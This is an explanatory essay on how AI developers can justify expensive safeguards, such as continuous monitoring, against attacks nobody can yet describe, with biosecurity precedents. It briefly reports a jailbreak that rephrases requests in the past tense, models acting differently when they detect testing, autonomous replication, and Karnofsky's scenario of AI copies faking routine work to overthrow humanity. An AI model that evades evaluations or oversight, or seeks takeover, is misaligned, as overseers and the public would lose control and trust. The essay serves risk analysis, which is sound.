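# Justifying Costly Safeguards Against Attacks That Cannot Yet Be Described

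## What it means to defend against an attack no one can describe

Companies that build the most capable AI systems spend part of their budget on preventing catastrophes. They worry that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, or that a model will do serious damage nobody asked for. Specialists can describe the attack in detail for some of these dangers, but for others they can only point to a worrying ability or name a disaster they want to avoid. They have no good answer when a finance director asks how the ability would lead to the disaster. The safeguard they want may still cost billions and take years to build.

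The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is worse when nobody can describe the attack, because it is hard to say what evidence to look for.

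### Three kinds of ignorance

An attack pathway is the sequence of steps an attacker, human or AI, takes to get from a capability to a harm. People who say "we don't know how it would happen" may be missing different parts of that description.

Sometimes defenders know how an attack would happen and lack only its probability. A shopkeeper in a new district can see that a burglar would come through the back window, but she has no record of how often burglars try. A similar case in AI is a beginner who uses a chatbot to produce a known pathogen. Biologists can list the stages of that work and test which ones a model really helps with, but estimates of how many people would try and how many would succeed are largely guesswork.

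In other cases, defenders can name the harm or the capability but not the pathway. Parents whose toddler has just learned to climb cannot say which chair or drawer she will use to reach the medicine, but they lock it up anyway. AI developers have faced a small version of this problem. They know which outputs they want to prevent, and they train models to refuse requests for dangerous instructions. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past this training with simple rephrasings, such as putting the harmful request in the past tense. Few defenders would have listed that as a step in an attack.

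A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software could clearly do great damage, but nobody can say through which flaw or in whose systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ranks novel cyber operations among the most serious threats because "they are unpredictable and scarce". This kind of route to harm is an unspecified pathway, meaning that no one can yet describe it, although people can name the harm or the capability behind it.

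Finally, the harm itself may be missing from the list. A family that wrote down its household dangers in 1985 would have thought of fire, flood and burglary, but almost certainly not of a stranger taking out loans in their name over a computer network. AI examples can be given only in hindsight, because naming a harm puts it on the list. In 2025 several developers added harmful manipulation and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running) to the dangers in their safety policies. These are weak examples, because researchers had discussed both for years before the companies listed them.

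Philosophers call this condition unawareness, or limited awareness. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* that a person has no control over which possibilities she is unaware of, and that any growth in her awareness takes her by surprise. She can acknowledge that her list of possibilities is incomplete by adding a catch-all, "something not on this list", but she still can't say what is missing.

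Disputes over expensive AI safeguards are mostly about unspecified pathways, and less about harms missing from the list. When only the probability is unknown, the analyst still has to make a hard estimate, but she can break it into steps and argue about each one.

### The working vocabulary

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. AI developers adopted threat modeling from computer security and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Analysts may start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to what an AI system would have to contribute, or start from something a model can do and work forward to its misuse. A finished threat model specifies particular tasks, the abilities an attacker would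 draw on and the other tools the attacker would need. An attack can therefore be described in more or less detail. "Hackers bring down a bank" names an actor and a harm, but without the steps it gives a defender almost nothing to block.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that, once reached, calls for stronger safeguards. A common example is the ability to give a beginner real help towards a known biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of a harm, so an organisation must estimate the risk before applying it. A trigger is the finding or event that obliges an organisation to put a safeguard in place. It can be a test result showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a completed threat model or a real incident.

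Developers set out such arrangements in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their models. Much of a typical framework consists of if-then commitments, under which the company adds a certain protection if tests show a certain ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists twelve companies with a framework, nine of which used capability thresholds. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

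A general safeguard is a defence meant to work against many attacks, including ones not yet described. A locked medicine cabinet is an example, because the lock works however a child reaches the cabinet. A filter that blocks questions about a single pathogen is too narrow to qualify. For AI systems, an obvious candidate is continuous monitoring, in which software and staff watch a model in use and step in when something looks wrong.

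Deep uncertainty means that nobody can defend a single probability for the outcomes, though specialists often use the term more widely. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, applies it wherever experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, which probabilities to use or how to value the results. The DMDU Society, an association of people who study such decisions, adds disagreement about which consequences to consider, which comes close to unawareness. Unawareness means that the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, whereas a decision-maker under deep uncertainty may have a complete list but no defensible odds. An unspecified pathway usually involves both conditions, because the harm is on the list but some routes to it are not, and the odds of the harm depend on the routes.

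### Why the usual calculation stalls

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis of a safeguard requires its cost and three other numbers: the probability of an attack, the loss if the attack succeeds, and the safeguard's effectiveness, meaning the share of attacks it would stop. The analyst multiplies these three numbers to get the expected benefit and compares it with the cost.

A warehouse owner considering a steel door can find all three numbers. Police records show how often thieves in the area break in through loading bays. Her stock list shows how much a van could carry away. Because thieves come through that door, she can ask a locksmith how many give up when they find it is steel. Each number depends on the same account of how the theft would happen. Without that account, all three become hard to get, though to different degrees.

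When an attack pathway has been described, an analyst can estimate its probability by asking how many people would attempt it and what share would get through each step. Nuclear engineers often have records of how frequently components fail, which are a better basis for an estimate. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI developers have no comparable history. Their risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do give often come from consulting experts. If nobody can name the steps of an attack, those experts have little to base a number on.

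The loss is somewhat easier to estimate, because defenders may be able to name the harm even when they can't describe how an attacker would cause it. But a blackout could last an afternoon or a month, depending on how the attacker gets in and how far he can go.

When no one can describe an attack, a safeguard's effectiveness is the hardest thing to estimate. A safeguard stops an attack by blocking some step in it, and a defender who does not know the steps cannot stage a realistic test. She wants to know the safeguard's coverage, which is the share of possible attacks, weighted by likelihood, that it would stop. Those possible attacks include ones nobody has thought of. Attackers also look for ways around a safeguard, as when a thief who sees a steel door tries the skylight. The methods of aviation safety, which deals mainly with unintentional failures, carry over poorly to an opponent who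 adapts. A safeguard that does well against every known attack may therefore have much lower coverage than its test results suggest.

The cost, meanwhile, is definite, because monitoring costs money every year whether or not an attack occurs. Given this imbalance, people can make the mistake of counting the benefit as zero because nobody can document it, or of assuming a catastrophe so large that any cost looks small.

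### Spend on descriptions, or spend on capability?

One answer is to spend only on threats that someone can describe, and there are good reasons for it. Other people can check a description, dispute it and find the step that would not work. Engineers can build a defence against the described attack and test whether it holds. Money spent on a vague fear is not available for a documented one. Without this rule, spending would also have no obvious limit, since anyone can imagine a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly reserves frontier safety frameworks mainly for risks with "a credible pathway to extreme harm". OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it has an identifiable causal pathway, under a framework that OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach. Neither organisation requires the attack to be likely. OpenAI can also place capabilities that do not meet its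 conditions in a research category, where part of the work is to develop the missing threat model.

Which attacks have been described depends on who has looked for them and how hard. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low. Red teams, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or money. An attacker may also find a flaw before the defenders do, in which case the attack is first fully described in the report on the damage.

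The rival answer is to spend on safeguards once a capability is great enough, whatever route an attack might take. Its supporters argue that testers can measure an ability before anyone has misused it, and that one ability may serve dozens of attacks, so a defender who waits for a description of each one will always be late. This argument matters most where the damage would be hard to undo. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, concedes that the conditions that could set off an AI catastrophe remain poorly understood. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the means to take over from a system or shut it down.

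Capability is an imperfect guide, though. A model that could help a terrorist with biology could also help a laboratory find drugs, and a heavy safeguard burdens both uses. It is hard to decide how much capability is too much without some idea of what it would be used for. Capability tests are also imperfect, because models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

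In practice the two answers overlap. METR observes that threat models inform the capability thresholds in developers' frameworks, so rules that seem to concern capability alone are often based on a described pathway. The answers conflict when the capability is clearly great but the threat model is still a sketch. The disagreement is then largely about the burden of proof, which can be impossible for either side to meet. If spending requires a description, supporters of the safeguard must show how the attack would happen, whereas if capability is enough, opponents must show that it will not lead to disaster by any route.

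### An invented example

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. The developer's security staff fear that a person, or the model itself, could use that skill to cause a national disaster, but they cannot say how. They propose to monitor everything the model does. In this invented example, monitoring would cost the developer $2bn a year and stop 40% of attacks, and a successful attack would cost society $500bn.

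The hypothetical loss is very large, but it is on the scale that the frameworks cover. OpenAI counts "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" as severe harm, and the British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes losses of tens of billions of pounds or more. The example assumes that monitoring would stop 40% of attacks, so six in ten would still get through. A real developer would struggle to establish that figure. The example does not specify the chance of an attack in any given year.

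Whoever has to approve the monitoring, or judge someone else's case for it, faces these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How likely is an attack when no one has described one?
2. Which defences work without knowledge of the attack, and is monitoring among them?
3. How could anyone arrive at a figure such as 40% for attacks that nobody has listed?
4. How likely would an attack have to be for the monitoring to be worth $2bn a year?
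5. If nobody can defend any probability, what rule should decide?
6. What keeps the same reasoning from justifying every precaution at any price?
7. Should the developer build the monitoring now or wait for better evidence, given the time it takes to get working, and when could it switch the monitoring off again?
8. What finding should trigger the spending, and how have such triggers worked at the companies that adopted them?
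9. Who should pay, when the developer bears the $2bn and society would bear the $500bn?

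## Estimating the chance of an attack that no one has described

The security staff in the invented example have spent months looking for a way their model's hacking skill could cause a national disaster and have found none. The finance director takes this as good news. The staff answer that the model is better at this kind of search than they are, so their failure is weak evidence that no such attack exists.

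The yearly chance of an attack depends on both whether a workable pathway exists and whether someone finds and uses it. The lack of a description is evidence mainly about whether the pathway exists, and even a perfect search would not establish how likely someone is to use one. A house with a loose window, for example, may go thirty years without a burglary because no burglar tries the window. An inspector who checks the windows can find out whether they are sound, but not how many burglars live nearby.

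### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, thinks people can often predict where a process will end without predicting how it will get there. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he would make the same guess about Garry Kasparov's next chess move as about a lesser grandmaster's, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict a single turn, but he expects to reach the airport.

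Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to AI on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess program Stockfish as the example instead of Kasparov. They argue that as a system gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it is after. If they are right, failing to find a pathway to an attack should lower the estimate very little, just as a beginner who studies the board and sees no way for Kasparov to win has mostly learned that she is weak at chess.

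To make this prediction, Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city. If the staff in the invented example fear a hostile government, they know roughly what the attacker wants, and the model supplies the skill. If they instead fear that the model will act by itself, they need separate evidence about what it is trying to do.

Chess players start with equal pieces. A decent amateur can beat Stockfish if the program starts without its queen, so a forecaster needs to know what resources each side has as well as which side is cleverer. The people who run a power grid can disconnect equipment and call the police, and these options help a good deal against a clever opponent.

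In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could outnumber human armed forces, even assuming the systems are no cleverer than people. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky suggests ways they might win, such as recruiting human allies or faking routine work on a company's servers, but only as examples. His argument depends on how many copies there could be. He thinks that if hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet were attacking civilisation over the internet, we should worry even without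 having seen their plan.

He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the systems would work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of whether they would want to for other essays. His estimate is therefore about whether such an attack would succeed once it had begun. It also concerns an enormous population of AIs, so it adds little to the case for guarding against a few criminals with access to one model.

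The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, object that the chess analogy leaves out the other AI systems people would have on their side against a hostile AI. They also doubt that extra intelligence helps much with long-range plans, because societies are chaotic and beyond some horizon the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They cite Swedish army test scores, on which the chief executives of large companies averaged lower than doctors, as a hint that leadership rewards qualities other than intelligence.

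This is less reassuring about computer break-ins, because Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which they group with engineering and research rather than with leadership. Their better reason for calm, at least for the developer in the invented example, is that defenders could use AI to prove that much more software is secure.

### The case for demanding a mechanism

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most probability estimates in this debate have no basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or her own judgment, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

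An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions similar to one caused by AI. Nor does anyone have a model of AI development comparable to the theory for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture.

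The only remaining basis for an estimate is people's judgment, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the published chart. Participants had months to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding, but few people changed their minds.

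A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and a rival who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Scoring will therefore almost never expose a forecaster who gives one-in-a-million dangers a 1% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters do overestimate such risks, partly because of who does the forecasting. Many AI researchers chose the field because they believe AI can change the world, and people who already fear AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

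A finance director cannot stop there, because she still has to approve or reject the monitoring.

These objections are strong against anyone who presents 3% as a measurement, but they apply only partly to the invented example. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about extinction and public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies. A $500bn attack would also resemble past events more than extinction would. An analyst could extrapolate from thousands of smaller cyberattacks, much as astronomers extrapolate from small asteroid impacts, although attackers' tools improve over time, which makes past attacks a less reliable guide.

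A good record of past failures can let people estimate the chance of another without knowing what would cause it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when their reservoirs first filled. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho were certain that they had solved the problems they met during construction, but the dam collapsed in 1976. Someone who knew only the record would have given it about a 1 in 300 chance of failing, without knowing how it might fail. AI developers can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe this way because they have no such record.

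Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

Another reader pointed out that a probability is useful only if we know which precautions it assumes. If astronomers could deflect any asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. The developer in the invented example therefore needs to estimate the chance of a successful attack with its existing defences but without the monitoring.

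### What a failed search proves

Much of this disagreement is about how good the search was. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a workable pathway exists, and let d be the probability that the search would find it if it does. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a pathway exists anyway:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that a pathway exists and the searchers miss it. The denominator is the chance that they find nothing for any reason, assuming they never mistake a useless pathway for a workable one.

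If 100 of 1,000 models offer a workable pathway, p is 10%. Searchers who find half of those pathways (a d of 50%) miss 50. They give 950 models a clean report, and 50 of those models, or 5.3%, are dangerous. If d is 90%, they miss only 10, and the dangerous share falls to 10 in 910, or 1.1%.

| Probability before the search | After a failed search, d = 50% | After a failed search, d = 90% |
|---|---|---|
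| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% |

Someone who accepts the chess argument starts near the bottom of the table and thinks d is low, because the searchers are weaker than the attacker. Someone who demands a mechanism starts near the top and trusts the search more. Even if both do the arithmetic correctly, the first can end up at 82% and the second at 1.1%.

Debating the value of d is worthwhile because people can find evidence about it. A search is more convincing when there are few places to look, as when a locksmith tries every door of a warehouse. It is also more convincing when the searchers have the attacker's skills, tools and time, and permission to carry out the attack in a realistic setting. The staff in the invented example are badly placed to search because the flaw may be in another company's software, which they have no right to probe, and exploiting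 it may take a later model. An outsider who knows only that they have seen no published attack has hardly searched, because a responsible researcher who found one might keep quiet.

Experts also miss things in familiar ways, such as overlooking how one part of a system can affect another. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. An engineer could have checked each part of these systems separately and found nothing wrong. When a pathway runs through the connections between parts, d is probably lower than the searchers think.

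A developer can test its searchers by hiding known flaws in a system and counting how many they find. It can also have two teams search separately. If each team finds about half of what the other found, d is roughly 50% for both. Both tests overestimate d, because someone had already thought of the hidden flaws, and teams with the same training tend to miss the same things. Two independent searches that find nothing, each with a d of 50%, would cut a 10% probability to 2.7%. Two teams that think alike might leave it close to 5.3%.

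Searchers' confidence in their own search is a poor substitute for testing it. When Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, answers given at odds of 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time. Those were lay people taking a quiz, but an error that large would matter in a search for attacks. If a team claims a d of 99% and the true value is 73%, a search that finds nothing lowers a 10% prior to 2.9%, but the team would report 0.1%.

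### Missing branches and vivid stories

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed in 1978 how easily people overlook what is missing from a list. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that will not start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed.

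The 93 students who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems". One smaller group saw no branches for starting, ignition or mischief. If they had given the missing causes the same weight as the first group did, they would have given "all other problems" 46.8%. They gave it 14%, and gave much of the rest to the causes they could see. For example, they gave the battery 43%, compared with 26% in the first group. The other smaller group, which saw no branches for battery, fuel or engine, gave "all other problems" 22.7%, when matching the first group would have required 61.1%.

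Twenty-nine professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, gave the catch-all 21.5% when the full tree implied 44.1%. The sample was small, but the later experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* had a similar result. People who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether people fail to think of the missing causes, find the categories ambiguous or trust whoever drew the tree. A security team's list of threats could mislead a board in any of these ways.

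The experiment gives a reason to distrust a low probability assigned to "other", especially when the people who wrote the list also chose the number. We can't derive a correction factor for AI from it, because the researchers knew which branches they had removed, while nobody knows how many attacks are missing from a list of AI attacks.

By contrast, people tend to overestimate dangers they can picture. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. They put botulism at 183 deaths when the true figure was 2, but diabetes at only 1,476 when it was about 39,000. Just discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, because it becomes easier to imagine.

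Detail can mislead in the same way, because adding a step to the story makes it more convincing but makes the attack less probable. Suppose an attack needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The whole attack has a 17% chance of working, but a listener who finds every step plausible may think it likely.

An organisation can make both mistakes at once, giving too much weight to the attack presented to it and too little to all the others. In a second fault-tree study, people who saw a fault tree with branches removed also thought the car less likely to fail at all. A team may therefore underestimate the total danger when it has described few attacks, and overestimate it when it has just spent a week writing scenarios.

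### Putting a number on the catch-all

Records of past attacks can sometimes be used to estimate the chance of a new kind. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose an analyst sorts reports of 40 security incidents by method and finds that ten methods appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will use a method not in the reports is 10 divided by 40, or 25%.

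If we pick one of the 40 reports at random, the chance that its method appears in none of the other 39 is exactly 10 in 40. The next incident should have about the same chance of using a method that appears in none of the reports, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

That condition is hard to meet because the incidents have to be independent, the mix of methods has to stay the same, and the reports have to be a fair sample. The analyst also has to sort the incidents sensibly. An analyst who groups all fraudulent emails together will count fewer one-off methods than one who separates them by the trick they use. With only 40 reports, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

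Attackers break these conditions on purpose. When defenders block a familiar method, attackers look for another, so the next incident is more likely to involve a new one. Criminals also copy whatever has just worked, which makes a new method less likely. A more capable model may open up methods that were impossible when the analyst collected her reports. She cannot tell from the count whether these effects together make a new method more or less likely.

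The 25% is also a share of incidents, so she still needs to know how often incidents happen and how bad they are. Suppose, for illustration, that described attacks have a 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If they account for three-quarters of the danger, the total chance is about 1.2%. But this assumes that undescribed attacks make up the same share of catastrophes as of ordinary incidents. She can't check that by counting reports if no catastrophe has happened.

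Economists and philosophers have also studied the catch-all by asking how a reasonable person should change her beliefs when she discovers a possibility she had not considered. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that she should take probability from the old possibilities in proportion to how likely she thought each one was. Say she had given three kinds of attack 60%, 30% and 10%. She discovers a fourth and gives it 20%, so the others fall to 48%, 24% and 8%. The first is still twice as likely as the second. She has to choose the 20% herself, because the rule does not determine it.

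Steele and Stefánsson are among the critics of this rule. A discovery can also change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. If a company learns that attackers have been bribing its cleaners, it should probably also worry more about bribed engineers. Karni later developed a more general version with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in which a discovery can rule out something that had seemed possible.

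In the original model, people always believe their current list of outcomes is complete, however often they have been surprised. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, drop that assumption and add an outcome called "none of the above". Their example is a choice between two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or have an effect that nobody has foreseen. A patient can assign the unforeseen effect a probability and a value that reflects her fear or hope. A discovery can make people feel less ignorant, as when explorers filled in the map, or more ignorant, as when biologists found the structure of DNA.

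Before the discovery, a person can therefore assign the catch-all a probability, and her choices can reveal it. The theory does not determine what that probability should be, so someone who assigns 1% and someone who assigns 30% can both be consistent.

Karni and Vierø also recall the French doctors in Panama who put the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew the disease well but did not know that their precaution was helping to spread it. A doctor who had set aside some probability for causes nobody had thought of would have been wiser than his colleagues, but he would still have had no reason to move the bowls.

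## Choosing defences that do not depend on the attack: the record of biosecurity

The French doctors in Panama could have protected some of their patients from yellow fever by hanging nets over the beds, even without knowing that mosquitoes carried it, because a net keeps off any biting insect. Governments preparing for epidemics and biological attacks have often listed the dangerous agents they knew of and bought a defence against each. They have also paid for defences that, like a net, can work without anyone knowing the specific threat in advance.

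### Buying from a list

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress wanted treatments ready for the next attack, but drug companies saw little money in products that might never be used. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 made the government a buyer for these products. According to *The Project BioShield Act*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service review, the government may commit to buying a product up to ten years before it is ready and may pay up to half the price early, as the company reaches agreed milestones.

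BioShield money can only go towards defences against agents that the Department of Homeland Security has determined pose "a material threat against the United States population sufficient to affect ...". In this material threat determination, the department has to name the weapon, but not who would use it or where. By 2014 the listed threats included anthrax, smallpox, plague, Ebola, nerve agents and radiation, and the government had committed about $3.3bn.

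| Threat | Main purchases | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 29 million doses of vaccine, about 145,000 doses of treatments | $1,454m |
| Smallpox | 24 million doses of vaccine, 1.7 million of an antiviral drug | $1,085m |
| Botulinum toxin | 200,000 doses of antitoxin | $476m |
| Radiation | Drugs that restore blood cells or limit the uptake of radioactive material | $235m |
| Nerve agents | A drug that stops seizures | $58m |

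About 90% of BioShield's money went to defences against anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin. The programme bought nothing against plague, typhus, Ebola, Marburg and several other agents on its list. The Congressional Research Service suggests some good reasons for these gaps. For example, an ordinary antibiotic may already work against an agent, or a treatment may be too hard to hand out in an emergency.

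The purchasing method limited the government's losses when a product failed. Under BioShield's first contract, the government promised the company VaxGen $879m for a new anthrax vaccine. When VaxGen missed a milestone in 2006, the government cancelled the contract and lost only about $2m. Successful products were expensive, though. One anthrax treatment cost about $4,200 a dose, and the government has to replace such stocks when they expire.

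No coronavirus was on the 2014 list. BioShield was meant for terrorism, so COVID-19 does not show that it failed at its purpose, but it was of little use against a disease that led to more than 20 million excess deaths. A deliberate attacker can also use such a list to choose an agent that nobody has prepared for.

Some of the purchases worked against more than their target. When mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread through many countries in 2022, American clinics used a vaccine that BioShield had bought for smallpox. *Viral Families With Pandemic Potential* (Adalja and Inglesby, 2025) notes that smallpox vaccines and antivirals protect against several viruses in the same family. Researchers have tried to get this kind of benefit on purpose.

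### Preparing for a virus nobody has met

In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases. The name stands for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. The entry was a useful reminder that such an epidemic could occur, but laboratories can't grow a pathogen that nobody has identified.

A new pandemic virus will probably belong to a family that scientists can study now. Adalja and Inglesby count 25 virus families that can infect people, and only some of them can spread widely through the air and lack good vaccines or drugs. In prototype-pathogen research, scientists prepare for a whole family by working on one member of it.

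Anthony Fauci, who led the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) for 38 years, explains the steps in the interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career*. Researchers pick the seven or eight most likely virus families, make a vaccine against one virus from each, and check in a small trial that it produces the right immune response. When a related virus appears, they adjust the vaccine and go straight to testing whether it prevents disease. Nipah, which causes regular small outbreaks, could be the prototype for its relatives. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* points out that a Nipah vaccine's sales would be a poor guide to the value of developing it, because much of the work would carry over to related viruses.

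Experts disagree about how many families to cover. *Public health round-up* reports that in 2024 the WHO and CEPI (the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development) called for research on entire families, regardless of how dangerous they seem. Concentrating on a few families is cheaper, but it has some of the weakness of a list, because someone has to guess which families matter.

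COVID-19 provides the best evidence that this kind of preparation works. Scientists had spent years studying two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, and had learned that a vaccine should target the spike protein on the virus's surface. They had also found a way to hold the spike in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, vaccine designers could reuse that work almost immediately. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in mid-March, and health services began vaccinating the public in December.

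*Respiratory mucosal vaccines for emerging viruses* attributes this speed to the earlier spike research, new vaccine technology and worldwide collaboration. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Governments also spent heavily and ordered doses before the trials had finished, and infections were so common that the trials produced results quickly. The world was also lucky that the virus came from a family scientists had studied for nearly two decades.

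### The value of a vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 CEPI set out the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what this would have achieved in the COVID-19 pandemic. They fitted a transmission model to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China, then simulated the pandemic with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome was released and 232 days earlier than it actually began.

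In the model, the earlier start prevented a further 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57% of all excess deaths in the period. More than half of the people saved lived in lower-middle-income countries, where vaccines had often arrived after the worst waves. The researchers valued the years of life saved at about $14 trillion.

This estimate generously assumes that governments keep their restrictions in place for as long as they really did. If they lift them over two months once enough people have had the vaccine, the number of deaths prevented falls to 5.76 million. Another generous assumption is that each country vaccinates at its actual pace, only earlier, so factories would have had to produce in April 2020 what they really produced from December. Fauci thinks researchers could probably have a promising vaccine in 100 days, but not enough doses for everybody.

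The published range, 7.7 to 8.7 million deaths, reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters, not these doubts about whether the mission would work. The model extends one that Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) used in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* to estimate that the real vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, counting only officially reported COVID-19 deaths. Some other estimates are several times lower, even over a longer period. CEPI paid for the 100-day study, although Barnsley and colleagues say they had full freedom in designing it.

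A treasury deciding whether to fund the mission would need to discount the $14 trillion further, because the model treats both the pandemic and a working vaccine as certain. Nobody knows when the next pandemic will come or whether vaccines can stop its virus.

### A trial run in 2026

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has since tested the mission. Regulators had already licensed a vaccine, Ervebo, against the best-known Ebola virus, but a related virus, Bundibugyo, caused this outbreak. CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (October 2026) confirmed that Bundibugyo had no approved vaccine. Researchers planned to test whether Ervebo would also protect people against it.

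*100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) gives CEPI's account of the early response. Within three days of the international emergency declaration, CEPI activated networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial specialists that it had set up in advance. The Serum Institute of India made enough vaccine substance for the first trials of one candidate in 14 days. The first volunteers received experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16.

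There was still no approved vaccine at the 100-day mark. According to Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), researchers did not start testing the efficacy of a purpose-made vaccine until the end of November. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths as of 2 December. Health workers were following up roughly 80% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%.

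Preparation clearly sped up the steps that CEPI had prepared, but it did much less for those that depended on local clinics, roads and security. Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI and were appealing for another $128m, concede that disease tracking in the area was too weak to support an effective vaccine campaign. A general defence may need many people to act quickly in turn, and only some of them work in a rich country's laboratories.

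### Defences that ignore which germ it is

Some defences do not even depend on the virus family. Most disease surveillance uses tests that detect only the germs they were designed to find. Pathogen-agnostic detection instead uses sequencing machines to read all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage. Software then looks for any sequence that keeps multiplying from week to week, as a spreading germ's would.

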